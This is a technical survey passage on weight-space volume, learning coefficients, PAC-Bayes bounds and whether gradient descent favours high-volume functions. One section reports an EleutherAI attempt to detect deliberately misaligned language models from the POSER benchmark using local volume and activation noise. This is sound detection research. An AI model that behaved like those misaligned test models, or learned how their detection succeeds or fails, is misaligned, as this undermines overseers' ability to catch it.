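The learning coefficient $\lambda$, the exponent at which volume shrinks with the tolerance, does not depend on the weight scale. Lau and colleagues prove that smooth changes of coordinates with a smooth inverse preserve $\lambda$. The key step is that, near a given point, such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor between two positive constants. It can therefore change the code length only by a bounded number of bits, while the code length grows without limit as the tolerance shrinks. The exponent stays the same, although the volume at any particular tolerance usually changes. For similar reasons, any smooth prior that is positive at the trained weights gives the same $\lambda$.

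In the one-unit model, slopes of 0.1 and 3 both have learning coefficient $\lambda = 1/2$ under every Gaussian prior. They differ by 6.1 or 2.6 bits, depending on the prior, but that difference is in the constant that $\lambda$ leaves out. The learning coefficient is therefore independent of the prior partly because it ignores differences between functions that can be determined only once a prior is chosen. A slope of zero does differ from the others in its multiplicity, which is 2 instead of 1. The logarithmic rise of $K_0$ at zero reflects the same extra volume.

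This invariance can simplify calculations. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) study networks whose units square their input. They rewrite the weights as matrices that determine the function directly, and calculate $\lambda$ from those. With $d$ inputs, $p$ outputs and $K$ units, a typical solution has $\lambda = K(d+p-1)/2$, as long as the network is not too wide. Each unit has $d+p$ weights but counts as $d+p-1$, because its input weights can be scaled up and its output weights scaled down to compensate without changing the function.

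*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) uses $\lambda$ to bound the expected error of a learner that draws weights at random, favouring those with low training loss. For ReLU networks, $\lambda$ is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest network that computes the true function, however large the trained network is. For example, a network with ten inputs, five hidden units and one output has 61 parameters including biases, so if it can compute the true function, $\lambda$ is at most 30.5.

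The theorem about coordinates doesn't guarantee that estimates of $\lambda$ are equally stable, because the sampler takes steps of a certain size in weight space. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) varied the scale of ReLU layers over eight orders of magnitude and found that the estimates stayed constant up to sampling error, provided the sampler adjusted its steps appropriately.

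As in Skalse's polynomial example, the coefficient still depends on the architecture. Lau and colleagues give a case with one weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$f(x, w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1 - w^8) f_2(x).$$

Here $f_1$ is a simple function, such as copying the input, and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. The simple function has $\lambda = 1/2$ and the random one has $\lambda = 1/16$, so the more complicated function has the lower coefficient. If the model used a single weight $v$ in place of $w^8$, both coefficients would be 1/2. The theorem does not cover this substitution because the eighth root, which converts $v$ back to $w$, is not smooth at zero.

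### Measures that ignore rescaling

Researchers have also tried to repair measures based on a single weight vector. Cullen and colleagues point out that repairs to flatness measures tend to be limited, for example to rescaling whole layers. Pal and Rai's correction handles each unit separately. Before estimating the probability of the data, they rescale every unit until the length $s$ of its incoming weight vector (bias included) and the length $t$ of its outgoing one satisfy

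$$s^{1-\gamma} = t^{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$ the incoming vector has length one, at $\gamma = 1$ the outgoing vector does, and at $\gamma = 0.5$ the two are equally long. For any fixed $\gamma$, the 20 rescaled copies of the clothing classifier gave the same estimate to within 0.02 natural units.

But $\gamma$ is a choice of prior, as Pal and Rai acknowledge. For the same classifier, the estimates at different values of $\gamma$ varied by about 12,400 nats, or 17,900 bits. They choose the value that makes the training data most probable, which is a reasonable rule for fitting a model, but the result still depends on the prior.

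Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, remove the effect of rescaling from PAC-Bayes bounds. These bounds limit the expected error on new data when the weights are drawn from a distribution $Q$, and they loosen as the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ from the prior $P$ grows. If $P$ is Gaussian, multiplying one unit's incoming weight by a large $\alpha$ and dividing its outgoing weight by $\alpha$ makes the divergence grow as $\alpha^2$, even though the functions stay the same.

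The bound provably remains valid if a map first converts the weights into quantities that rescaling can't change. For ReLU networks, these are the products of the weights along each path from input to output, together with the signs of the weights. This conversion never increases the divergence. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) uses path products for the same purpose, since searching over all rescalings may be difficult.

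In the one-unit model, the product of the two weights follows the Bessel density calculated above. If $Q$ is the prior restricted to slopes within the tolerance, the converted divergence equals the volume code length. This length is unchanged by rescaling but still depends on the prior's standard deviation.

Computing the exact divergence is impractical for larger networks, because the products do not follow Gaussian distributions and different paths share weights. Rouchouse and colleagues instead search for the fixed rescaling that gives the smallest ordinary divergence, and prove that their algorithm finds it when the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero. On networks that classified handwritten digits and small photographs, this typically cut the divergence to about a quarter and halved the bound on the error. Some bounds that had been too weak to be useful became informative. Much of the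 apparent complexity in the original bounds therefore came from the scale of the weights.

### Tolerance and inputs

The tolerance and the inputs used to judge equivalence also affect the result. For the language model Pythia 31M, Scherlis and Belrose found that halving the tolerance adds about half a bit per weight. If two networks of the same size both follow this rule, changing the tolerance shifts both by the same number of bits and their ranking stays the same. But Fan and colleagues found that when networks classified points on a spiral, the choice of loss threshold could change which of two minima looked larger, though not for most of their other tasks. The inputs matter because pixels that never vary leave weights free, and Scherlis and Belrose's test images of digits had several such pixels. Adding training examples almost always shrank the volumes that Fan and colleagues measured.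 The learning coefficient also depends on the distribution of the data.

### Priors and universal computers

Kolmogorov complexity also depends on a choice, that of the universal computer. But switching computers changes a function's complexity by at most a constant, the length of a translator that works for every function. This constant can be large enough to change the ranking of two simple functions, but it matters less as functions become more complex.

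Some changes of prior come with a similar guarantee. If the new density is at least $c$ times the old one at every weight vector, no function's code becomes more than $\log_2(1/c)$ bits longer. Doubling the standard deviation of a Gaussian prior over $D$ weights satisfies this with $c = 2^{-D}$, so it adds at most one bit per weight, or up to a billion bits for a network with a billion weights. A translator's length, by contrast, doesn't depend on the network's size.

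Halving the standard deviation gives no guarantee, because the narrower density falls off too quickly for any positive $c$ to work. In the one-unit model, reducing the standard deviation from 2 to 1 adds 2 bits to the code for a slope of 3, 31 bits for a slope of 30, and 324 bits for a slope of 300.

The comparison fails because a universal computer can simulate every other computer, whereas a Gaussian prior does not contain other priors. A mixture of priors does contain its members, and if a prior has share $2^{-\ell}$ of the mixture, the mixture's code length for any function is at most $\ell$ bits longer than that prior's. For weights on a finite grid, one could in principle mix all computable priors, giving each a share that depends on the length of its shortest description. The resulting code length would equal $K(f)$ up to a constant for every function the network can compute, but,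 like $K(f)$, it would be impossible to calculate.

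## What has been measured in trained networks

Every trained network has a definite local volume once a prior and a tolerance are fixed, but nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size, so the available figures are estimates from random samples. Scherlis and Belrose obtained theirs by improving a method that Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) used in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* to compare networks that generalize well with those that generalize badly.

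### Measuring a region along random lines

The method has three steps.

1. Choose a random direction $u$ in weight space.
2. Move the weights in that direction until the network's predictions differ from the trained network's by 0.01 nats. The difference is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over held-out inputs. A binary search finds the distance $r(u)$ at which this happens.
3. Repeat for many directions, and convert the distances into a volume.

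For a network with $n$ weights, the conversion is

$$V = \omega_n\,\mathbb{E}_u\big[r(u)^n\big],$$

where $\omega_n$ is the volume of an $n$-dimensional ball of radius 1. In two dimensions, for example, a region that extends one unit in half of all directions and two units in the other half has an average $r^2$ of 2.5, so its area is $2.5\pi$.

Huang and colleagues stopped each line where the training loss passed 0.1. Scherlis and Belrose used the KL divergence instead. It needs no labels and is zero at the trained weights by definition, so it works even partway through training, when the loss is not at a minimum. They also replaced $r^n$ with an integral of the prior density along the line, which turns the volume into a probability and keeps the result finite when a line never leaves the region.

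### Why the plain version misses most of the volume

A random line in a high-dimensional space has a small component in almost every direction, so its components in the steepest directions make it leave the region early. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with a half-width of 1 in 500 of them and 100 in the other 500. Its volume is $100^{500} = 10^{1000}$ times that of the unit ball. A typical random line has half its squared length in the narrow directions, so it leaves the region at a distance of about $\sqrt2$. Estimating the volume from this distance gives $2^{500}$, or about $10^{150}$, times that of the unit ball, which is too small by about 850 orders of magnitude. With a million weights in the same proportions, the shortfall would be about 850,000 orders of magnitude.

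The formula is still correct on average. Lines that lie almost entirely in the wide directions are long enough to make up for the shorter ones, but they are so rare that no feasible sample contains one. In practice, the longest line in the sample determines nearly the whole estimate, and drawing more lines barely improves it.

The method almost always underestimates the local volume. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds $k$ times its average with probability at most $1/k$, so the chance of overestimating the volume by 100 orders of magnitude is at most $10^{-100}$. The estimate is therefore a near-certain lower bound on the local volume, which gives a near-certain upper bound on the code length. Of two estimates for the same network, the larger is almost certainly the better.

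Scherlis and Belrose reduce the shortfall by sampling flat directions more often. They multiply each random direction by a matrix that stretches it along the weights that matter least, then correct the formula for the uneven sampling. In the ellipsoid example, the ideal matrix would stretch the wide directions and shrink the narrow ones, each by a factor of 10. The region is then a ball of radius 10 in the new coordinates, so every line gives the exact answer, $10^{1000}$.

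For a real network, the matrix has to come from an estimate of the loss's curvature in each direction. Adam, a common training algorithm, already keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, which roughly measures curvature. On a digit classifier with 4,810 weights, using this average worked about as well as calculating each weight's curvature directly. The full curvature matrix, which also covers combinations of weights, was hardly better than no correction. This surprised Scherlis and Belrose, who suspect that the flattest directions near the trained weights are slightly misaligned with those in which the region extends furthest.

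How much of the shortfall remains is unknown. They suggest checking the estimates against a slower method based on Langevin sampling, the technique researchers use to estimate the learning coefficient. Other sampling methods can cover more than one region. One is the density-of-states method, which Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) applied to networks with binary weights in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*.

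### Volume falls as networks learn

Besides the digit classifier, Scherlis and Belrose measured the language model Pythia 31M and an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The local volume of both networks shrank during training. Pythia's dropped rapidly at first, then declined smoothly and roughly exponentially. A smaller volume corresponds to a longer description, so volume should shrink as a network learns more and takes more bits to describe.

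They also trained a "poisoned" copy of the image classifier, rewarding it for correct answers on the usual images and wrong answers on a separate set. For much of training, the poisoned network had the larger volume, because the conflicting objective slowed its learning. At around 30,000 steps, its volume fell below that of the normal network. At about the same time, the losses on the separate set and on ordinary validation images diverged strongly. The poisoned network's final volume was also smaller when they measured volume using only the ordinary training images, on which the two networks behave alike.

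Huang and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern with the plain method. They trained a normal network and a poisoned one to recognize house numbers in street photographs. Both classified every training image correctly, but the normal one scored 97.1 percent on new images and the poisoned one 28.2 percent. Regions around normal networks were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around poisoned ones, a difference of more than 33,000 bits.

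These results support volume as a measure of complexity, but they don't favour it over the code length of a single weight vector. A poisoned network has to give right answers on one set of images and wrong answers on another set of the same kind. No simple rule separates the two sets, so the network has to memorize, which should also make its weights harder to compress.

A network with a small volume can still generalize well. Fan and colleagues repeated the poisoning experiment on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and found that adding mislabelled examples, equal to 3 percent of the training set, usually shrank the volume noticeably, but that adding correctly labelled examples shrank it too. A network trained on 60,000 digits scored about 98 percent on new ones, against 68 percent for a network trained on 60. Yet the better network had the smaller volume when both volumes were measured using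 the loss on the same 60 examples. Volume therefore seems to reflect how much a network has learned, whether or not what it learned is useful.

They also found that the region's volume shrank as the amount of training data grew. For a simple digit classifier, the longest distance to the edge of the region was proportional to the number of training examples raised to the power −0.18, so each tenfold increase in data added about 0.6 bits per weight to the code length.

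Volume and compressed size give conflicting measures of description length during grokking, the late switch from memorizing to generalizing. Fan and colleagues trained small networks on arithmetic modulo 97. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss hardly changed, but accuracy on new equations rose sharply and the volume shrank steadily. In experiments by DeMoss and colleagues, the compressed file also shrank as the network began to generalize. The single-vector code therefore became shorter, while the volume code apparently became longer.

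The comparison is inexact because DeMoss and colleagues used transformers, whereas Fan and colleagues used networks with one hidden layer and measured volume without a prior. Without a prior, a change in weight size could account for part of the fall. The comparison also depends on the choice of code. The compressor of DeMoss and colleagues favours low-rank weight matrices, and a prior that did the same would give the generalizing network more mass than plain volume does.

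### Two unsuccessful applications

EleutherAI, where Scherlis and Belrose developed the estimator, later tested whether local volume has other uses. In one study, it measured local volume in randomly initialized networks with different depths, activation functions and weight scales. Earlier work by Teney and colleagues suggested that deeper networks and larger weights would produce more complex functions, which should have smaller volumes, but the measurements showed no such effect.

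EleutherAI then trained the networks on modular addition. Volume generally fell during training, as before, but it did not predict which networks would learn well. Networks with ReLU units had similar volumes to those with GELU units, a smoother variant, although more of the GELU networks grokked. The estimator may be partly responsible, because it underestimates volume by an amount that depends on the region's shape, and this amount may differ between architectures by more than the volumes do.

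In the second study, which was about detecting unusual behaviour, EleutherAI reasoned that a strategizing model might be more sensitive to small changes in its weights, and so have a smaller local volume. The test used POSER, a benchmark with language models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Adding random noise to the models' internal activations changed the behaviour of the misaligned models more than that of the aligned ones, and this difference separated the two groups well. Adding noise to the weights separated them poorly, and it changed the misaligned models' behaviour slightly less on average, the opposite of the prediction.

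EleutherAI also computed a local volume for each input to see whether anomalous inputs stood out. Each method's score was the probability that it ranked a random anomalous input above a random normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. Treating small volumes as suspicious scored 0.380. Comparing distances along a fixed set of directions scored 0.572, and looking for outliers among the activations scored 0.762. EleutherAI has no current plans to continue this research.

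These failures are stronger evidence against using local volume to detect misaligned models than against treating volume as a description length, because a misaligned model may not take more bits to describe than an aligned one.

### Bits per weight in Pythia 31M

Scherlis and Belrose estimate a probability of one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ for Pythia 31M, which corresponds to a volume code length of about 1.2 billion bits. Pythia 31M has 30,494,720 weights, according to the table of sizes in EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped* model card, so the code length is about 39 bits per weight. This is more than an ordinary weight file takes, which is 0.49 billion bits at 16 bits per weight and 0.98 billion at 32.

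The volume code thus appears to be more than twice as long as a code for one weight vector, although by a theorem it can never be longer. The theorem compares the exact mass of a whole fibre with the mass of one of its members, under the same prior. The estimate for Pythia differs from that comparison in three ways.

- **It probably undershoots the volume.** Every order of magnitude that the random lines miss adds 3.3 bits to the code length.
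- **It covers one region.** Equivalent weight settings that no suitable straight line reaches are left out.
- **It uses a different prior.** A 16-bit file spends 16 bits on every weight, whatever its value. Under a Gaussian prior, a weight five standard deviations from zero takes 18 bits more than a weight at zero specified to the same absolute precision.

Symmetric copies of the region explain almost none of the gap. The configuration file in *pythia-31m (fp32)* lists six layers with 1,024 hidden units in each feedforward part. Reordering the units of one layer gives $1024!$ equivalent settings, which would save 8,769 bits, or about 53,000 bits across all six layers. That is 0.004 percent of the estimate. Reordering the eight attention heads in each layer would save another 92 bits across all layers.

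The tolerance doesn't explain the gap either. Halving it adds about half a bit per weight, so raising it from 0.01 to 10 nats, a factor of 1,000, would save only about 5 bits per weight. A model with a loss of 10 nats has a perplexity of over 20,000 and is useless. The figure also can't be compared directly with the quantization experiments of Urdshals and colleagues, which allowed the loss to rise by 0.5.

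That leaves the undershoot and the prior, which a simple calculation could separate. The weight vectors that round to the same 16-bit file fill a small box in weight space. If the network's behaviour stays within the tolerance throughout the box, the box lies inside the region, so its prior mass is a lower bound on the local volume. If the trained weights had the same spread as the prior, the box would have a code length of about 13.5 bits per weight, and the estimate of 39 would be far too high. For the box to have a code length of 39 bits per weight, the trained weights would typically have to be more than six times as large as the initial ones. Until someone does this calculation with the actual weights, 39 bits per weight is only a weak upper limit.

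### The disagreement over exponents

Halving the tolerance shrinks Pythia's estimated volume by half a bit per weight, so the volume is roughly proportional to the tolerance raised to the power $n/2$, where $n$ is the number of weights. The image classifier gave a similar result for tolerances between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-2}$ nats. A regular model, in which the loss curves upwards in every direction, has the same exponent. For Pythia 31M, $n/2$ is about 15.2 million, whereas Urdshals and colleagues estimated learning coefficients in the hundreds for models of the same family.

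Scherlis and Belrose propose two explanations. The first is that they measured KL divergence from the trained network instead of training loss, which is more degenerate. The second is that their Gaussian prior limits how far flat directions can extend. They suggest testing the second by replacing the Gaussian weighting with a quadratic term in the cost function.

Neither explanation seems sufficient. If a network predicts the true probabilities exactly, its expected excess loss equals the KL divergence, so the choice between them can matter only to the extent that the network's predictions are wrong. A weight with no effect adds nothing to the exponent under any fixed prior, so a prior that cuts off flat directions should not make them look curved. An added quadratic term would make them look curved, because it curves every direction.

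A simpler explanation is the sampling method. Suppose the loss is quadratic but depends on only 100 of 1,000 weights, so the true exponent is 50. A random line nearly always has some component along those 100 weights, so the distance to the edge of the region is proportional to the square root of the tolerance $\varepsilon$. The formula raises this distance to the power 1,000, so each line gives a volume proportional to $\varepsilon^{500}$, as if the loss depended on every weight. The rare lines that would correct the exponent are missing from the sample. Sampling flat directions more often raises the estimated volume but leaves the exponent unchanged.

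The exponent measured for Pythia, 15.2 million, must be too high. Scherlis and Belrose measured the KL divergence on 10,926 tokens (words or pieces of words), so at least 39,378 of the vocabulary's 50,304 entries never occurred. Each entry has its own 256 input weights, so at least 10.1 million weights, a third of the model, could not affect the result. The true exponent on that text is therefore at most 10.2 million.

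The estimated learning coefficients, on the other hand, are probably too low. The sampler that Urdshals and colleagues used pulls the weights back towards the trained ones, which hides directions with little curvature. If the loss grows as $hw^2/2$ in some direction, that direction should add 1/2 to the coefficient. With their settings ($n\beta = 30$ and a pull of strength 300), it adds only

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{30h}{30h + 300} = \frac{h}{2(h+10)},$$

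which is 0.045 for $h = 1$ and 0.005 for $h = 0.1$. The samples also strayed far from the trained network's behaviour. The estimate is 30 times the average rise in loss, so a coefficient of 100 means that the loss rose by 3.3 nats, while the theory describes tolerances close to zero.

Deep linear networks would be a fairer test, because theory gives their exponents. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* used them to check the Langevin method. If the argument about random lines is right, the local-volume method would give an exponent of half the number of weights for these networks too, even where the true exponent is much lower.

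## Whether training favours functions with more volume

Volume code lengths would help to predict which function a network will learn, and how well that function will handle new examples, if training picked each function that fits the data with a probability proportional to its prior mass. Training would then be about a thousand times as likely to find one function as another whose code is ten bits longer, and a theorem would bound the expected error on new data. Several groups have tested whether training behaves this way, with conflicting results.

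### From prior mass to expected error

David McAllester proved the theorem in 1998, and Valle Pérez and colleagues applied it to neural networks. Let $U$ be the set of functions that fit all $m$ training examples, and let $P(U)$ be their total prior mass. Suppose a learner draws a function from $U$ with a probability proportional to its prior mass. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training examples, the expected error rate on new examples is at most

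$$\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(U)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta} + 2\ln m + 1}{m}.$$

The first term usually dominates, so the limit is roughly $\ln(1/P(U))/m$. This is a PAC-Bayes bound in which the learner's distribution is the prior restricted to $U$, so $\ln(1/P(U))$ is the divergence of the learner's distribution from the prior. $\ln(1/P(U))$ is also the volume code length, in nats, of the message that the function fits the training data.

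The target function, which generated the labels, belongs to $U$, so $P(U)$ is at least as large as the target's prior mass, and the target's volume code length limits the error. In the earlier example based on the counting argument of Buzaglo and colleagues, a network with 4,400 bits of weights computes a target whose volume code length is at most 600 bits, or 416 nats. With 10,000 training examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the expected error is at most 4.4 percent. If we knew only the 4,400-bit code length of one weight vector under the same prior, the limit would be 31 percent.

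Fewer functions fit a larger training set, so $P(U)$ falls as $m$ grows, and the limit falls more slowly than $1/m$.

To estimate $P(U)$ for image classifiers, Valle Pérez and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process. In an infinitely wide network with random weights, the outputs for any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, which makes the probability of a set of labels much easier to estimate. They trained networks on 10,000 images and merged the ten classes into two groups, so guessing would be wrong about half the time. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, gave these results:

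| Images | Measured error | PAC-Bayes limit |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 2.3% | 14.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 7.1% | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 32.0% | 66.4% |

The limits put the three tasks in the right order, but the one for CIFAR-10 is worse than guessing. Working backwards from the formula gives roughly 2,000 bits for the labels of the 10,000 digits under this prior and about 9,500 for those of the CIFAR-10 images, compared with 10,000 for purely random labels. The limits also depended on the width of the prior, and rose above 50 percent when Valle Pérez and colleagues used the spread of the weights they measured after training.

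### Learning by guessing

A learner can pick functions in proportion to their prior mass by repeatedly drawing random weights from the prior until a draw fits the training data. This procedure is called guess-and-check, and its error has a simple bound.

Suppose that a random draw computes the target function with probability $p$. The target fits any training set, so the learner needs at most $1/p$ guesses on average. A function with an error rate above $\varepsilon$ fits $m$ random examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The chance that the learner stops at such a function is therefore at most about $e^{-\varepsilon m}/p$. To keep this chance below $\delta$, it is enough that

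$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \frac{\ln\frac{1}{p} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{m}.$$

If a draw computes the target with probability $p = 2^{-20}$, 370 examples are enough for an error of at most 5 percent with 99 percent confidence. Pakman and colleagues explain that the learner in effect chooses from about $1/p$ hypotheses, however many functions the network could compute. The classical bound for a finite set of hypotheses then applies, with $-\ln p$ in place of the logarithm of the set's size.

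The sender in relative entropy coding also searches by guess-and-check, but looks for one particular function, while the learner accepts any function that fits. In both cases, the number of guesses is about two to the power of a volume code length.

Nobody could train a large network by guessing weights at random. The bounds apply to ordinary training only if gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, finds functions with roughly the same probabilities as guessing would. Valle Pérez and colleagues informally assumed that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small batch of examples at each step, samples the weights with zero training error almost uniformly. In one check with their seven-input network, SGD and random sampling both had an error of 5.8 percent.

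### Gradient descent as a Bayesian sampler

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the assumption on individual functions. For each experiment, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks, starting each from new random weights and stopping as soon as it classified every training example correctly. They counted how often training arrived at each function, treating two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same yes-or-no answers on a test set.

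Under the assumption, training should find a function $f$ in $U$ with probability $P(f)/P(U)$, its Bayesian posterior probability. Gaussian-process estimates of this probability agreed well with the observed frequencies for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, for images, film reviews and radar data, and for several variants of SGD. The posterior probabilities of functions that fit the training data varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD mostly found functions from the tiny fraction with the highest probabilities.

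This is the most direct evidence that volume predicts what a network learns, because it compares the probabilities of individual functions. A factor of ten between the two probabilities is an error of only 3.3 bits, whereas the volume code lengths differ by hundreds of bits or more. But the comparison covers only functions that training found, because no feasible number of runs could measure how often training finds an improbable one. The Gaussian process is exact only for infinitely wide networks, so Mingard and colleagues used wide layers to stay close to that limit. They also found smaller differences between optimizers and between batch sizes, which volume can't explain.

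### Random guessing against gradient descent

The stronger volume hypothesis is that, among all the weights that fit the training data, those that generalize well fill a much larger volume than those that generalize badly, so almost any method of fitting the data would find a good solution. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* with methods that do not use gradients, including guess-and-check. Guessing is feasible only for very small training sets, since a network that answered at random would fit $n$ yes-or-no labels once in $2^n$ tries. They used 2 to 32 training images from two classes and a version of the LeNet image classifier with over 10,000 weights, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The guessed networks classified new images about as accurately as those trained with SGD.

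Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, trace this result to a poor choice of initial weights for SGD. Weights between −1 and 1 give large outputs, so the loss is already close to zero once the network classifies every training image correctly. The gradient then almost vanishes, and training nearly stops while some images are still close to the boundary between the classes. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the initialization of Chiang and colleagues, SGD reached 83.6 percent accuracy on new images, compared with 82.8 percent for guessing. With a standard initialization, SGD reached 96.3 percent, while guessing did no better than before.

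Volume cannot explain why SGD learned much better classifiers under some uniform initializations than under others that differed only in scale. In these ReLU networks, multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive number rescales both classes' outputs but never changes which is higher. Changing the scale of a layer's uniform prior therefore leaves the prior mass of every classifier the same, so the volume code lengths were identical under all of these initializations.

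Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted all 16 images. Further training improved accuracy on new images in almost every case. They conclude that the functions SGD prefers fill only a small part of the volume that fits the training data.

Differences in training length may partly explain why Peleg and Hein's results conflict with those of Mingard and colleagues. Mingard and colleagues stopped training when the network first classified the whole training set correctly, whereas Peleg and Hein made 60 passes through the data, which gave SGD time to move the decision boundary away from the training images. Training length can't be the whole explanation, because after a single pass SGD already did better than guessed networks with a similar loss, corrected for weight scale.

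Varying the network's width and depth separated the effects of training and architecture. Wider networks generalized better when trained with SGD, but guessed networks stayed about equally accurate as width increased, and the probability that a guess fitted the training data did not change. Deeper guessed networks were less accurate, and deeper SGD-trained networks were either less accurate too or no better. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth at these small sample sizes to the architecture.

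*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) gives the first proof that guess-and-check can be worse than gradient descent. The proof concerns matrix factorization, where the task is to reconstruct a matrix from a few measurements by fitting a product of other matrices. As the layers become wider, the accuracy of guess-and-check falls to chance, because the entries of a product of two wide random matrices are almost independent and fitting some of them doesn't help predict the rest. Adding layers makes guess-and-check more accurate, the opposite of what Peleg and Hein observed. In a product of many random matrices a few directions dominate, which favours simple, low-rank matrices.

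### Sorting weights by test accuracy

Guessing becomes impossible for larger training sets, but methods from statistical physics can estimate volumes without it. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treated the weights as particles moving within a bounded range. Simulations of this motion gave estimates of how much of weight space has each combination of training loss and performance on new data. Entropy here is the logarithm of that volume. On four tasks, the performance level with the most volume at low training loss was generally as good as that of the networks SGD found, or better. The journal version, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), reports that this advantage was greater for narrower networks and had faded by a width of 1,000 units.

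Pakman and colleagues suggest that the amount of training data explains why these results differ from those of Peleg and Hein, who used at most 32 examples. Pakman and colleagues tested networks with 30, 300 and 600 training images from ten classes. Each network had between 75,958 and 151,862 weights, and each weight was either +1 or −1, so volume is a count of weight settings.

They estimated these numbers with the Wang–Landau algorithm, which Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024), in *Density of states in neural networks*, had earlier used to count settings by training error alone. Let $g(A, Q)$ be the estimated number of settings with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. The algorithm starts by setting every estimate to 1 and then takes a random walk through weight space:

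1. Flip a few weights at random and calculate the new accuracies, $A'$ and $Q'$.
2. Accept the change with probability $g(A,Q)/g(A',Q')$, or always if this ratio is above 1. The walk therefore tends towards accuracies that seem rare.
3. Multiply the estimate for the current pair of accuracies by a fixed factor, which makes the walk less likely to return there.

Once the walk has visited every pair about equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true numbers. The algorithm then repeats the walk with a smaller factor to refine them. The longest run took 645 hours.

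Among the settings that fit every training image, the numbers peak sharply at one test accuracy, which is almost certainly close to what a random draw from those settings would score. The table shows how many percentage points full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training data at every step, scored above this peak:

| Images | Network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
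| MNIST | Base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| MNIST | Deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| MNIST | Wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

The gap is smaller at 600 examples than at 30 in every row, although it grows again after 300 for the deeper network on MNIST. Gradient descent still has an advantage of at least 5 points at 600 examples, and nobody knows whether that advantage would disappear with more data.

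On MNIST, the trend also depends on whether the advantage is measured as the difference between the error rates or as their ratio. With 30 examples, the base network misclassified 71.5 percent of new images under random sampling and 41.3 percent after gradient descent, a ratio of 1.7. With 600 examples, the error rates were 25.0 and 11.5 percent, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio also rose for the other two networks, so the difference shrank partly because both methods made fewer errors. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell for all three networks, which is better evidence for the proposed explanation.

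Dataset size alone probably does not explain the conflict with Yang and colleagues either. Their digit classifier was trained on only 250 images, and another of their tasks, separating points on a spiral, used 40 points. Both numbers are within the range where Pakman and colleagues found a clear advantage for gradient descent. But the digit classifier had only 362 weights, or about 0.7 images per weight, while the networks of Pakman and colleagues had fewer than 0.01 images per weight. The amount of data per weight might therefore matter, which would also fit the fading advantage in wide networks. However, when Pakman and colleagues doubled the hidden layer's width, the accuracy of random sampling on MNIST rose by about two points, whereas it should have fallen if this explanation were right.

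### Many functions or one

Both studies group weights by how accurately they classify new data, so each volume is a total over many functions. A description length depends on the fibre of a single function, and one group of functions can have more total volume than another even if its individual functions have less. For example, there are about $2^{7200}$ times as many ways to label 10,000 images in ten classes with 25 percent of them wrong as with 11.5 percent wrong. Even if a particular labelling with 11.5 percent wrong had $2^{5000}$ times the prior mass of a typical one with 25 percent wrong, the less accurate labellings could still have far more volume in total. The peak in the experiments of Pakman and colleagues therefore doesn't show that gradient descent found a function with a small prior mass.

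The result still matters for the assumption behind the PAC-Bayes bound. A learner that picked each function in proportion to its prior mass would usually land near the peak, but gradient descent scored well above the peak. Gradient descent may favour functions with large individual volumes even more strongly than proportional sampling would, or it may favour something else, such as a wide margin between the classes. Finding out which would require estimating $P(f)$ for the functions gradient descent finds in the same networks.

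Pakman and colleagues regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of the preference for simple functions, not as a separate explanation. Whether a set of weights generalizes well depends on the data outside the training set, so the same volume of weights could generalize well for one target and badly for another, whereas the prior over functions does not depend on the target.

### Volume and the amount of data

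If training favours volume, the solution it finds should have more volume than other solutions that fit the same data but that training does not reach. Fan and colleagues compared networks trained on 60 and on 60,000 digits. This tests the prediction because the network trained on 60,000 also fits the 60 digits, but training on those 60 alone never finds it. That network had the smaller volume, as predicted, although it was the better classifier.

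For digits, clothing, house numbers and CIFAR-10, the solution from training on a smaller dataset always had more volume than the solutions from larger datasets when volume was measured on the smaller dataset. This supports the idea that training favours volume. It also contradicts the common claim that solutions with more volume generalize better, at least when the solutions come from different amounts of data.

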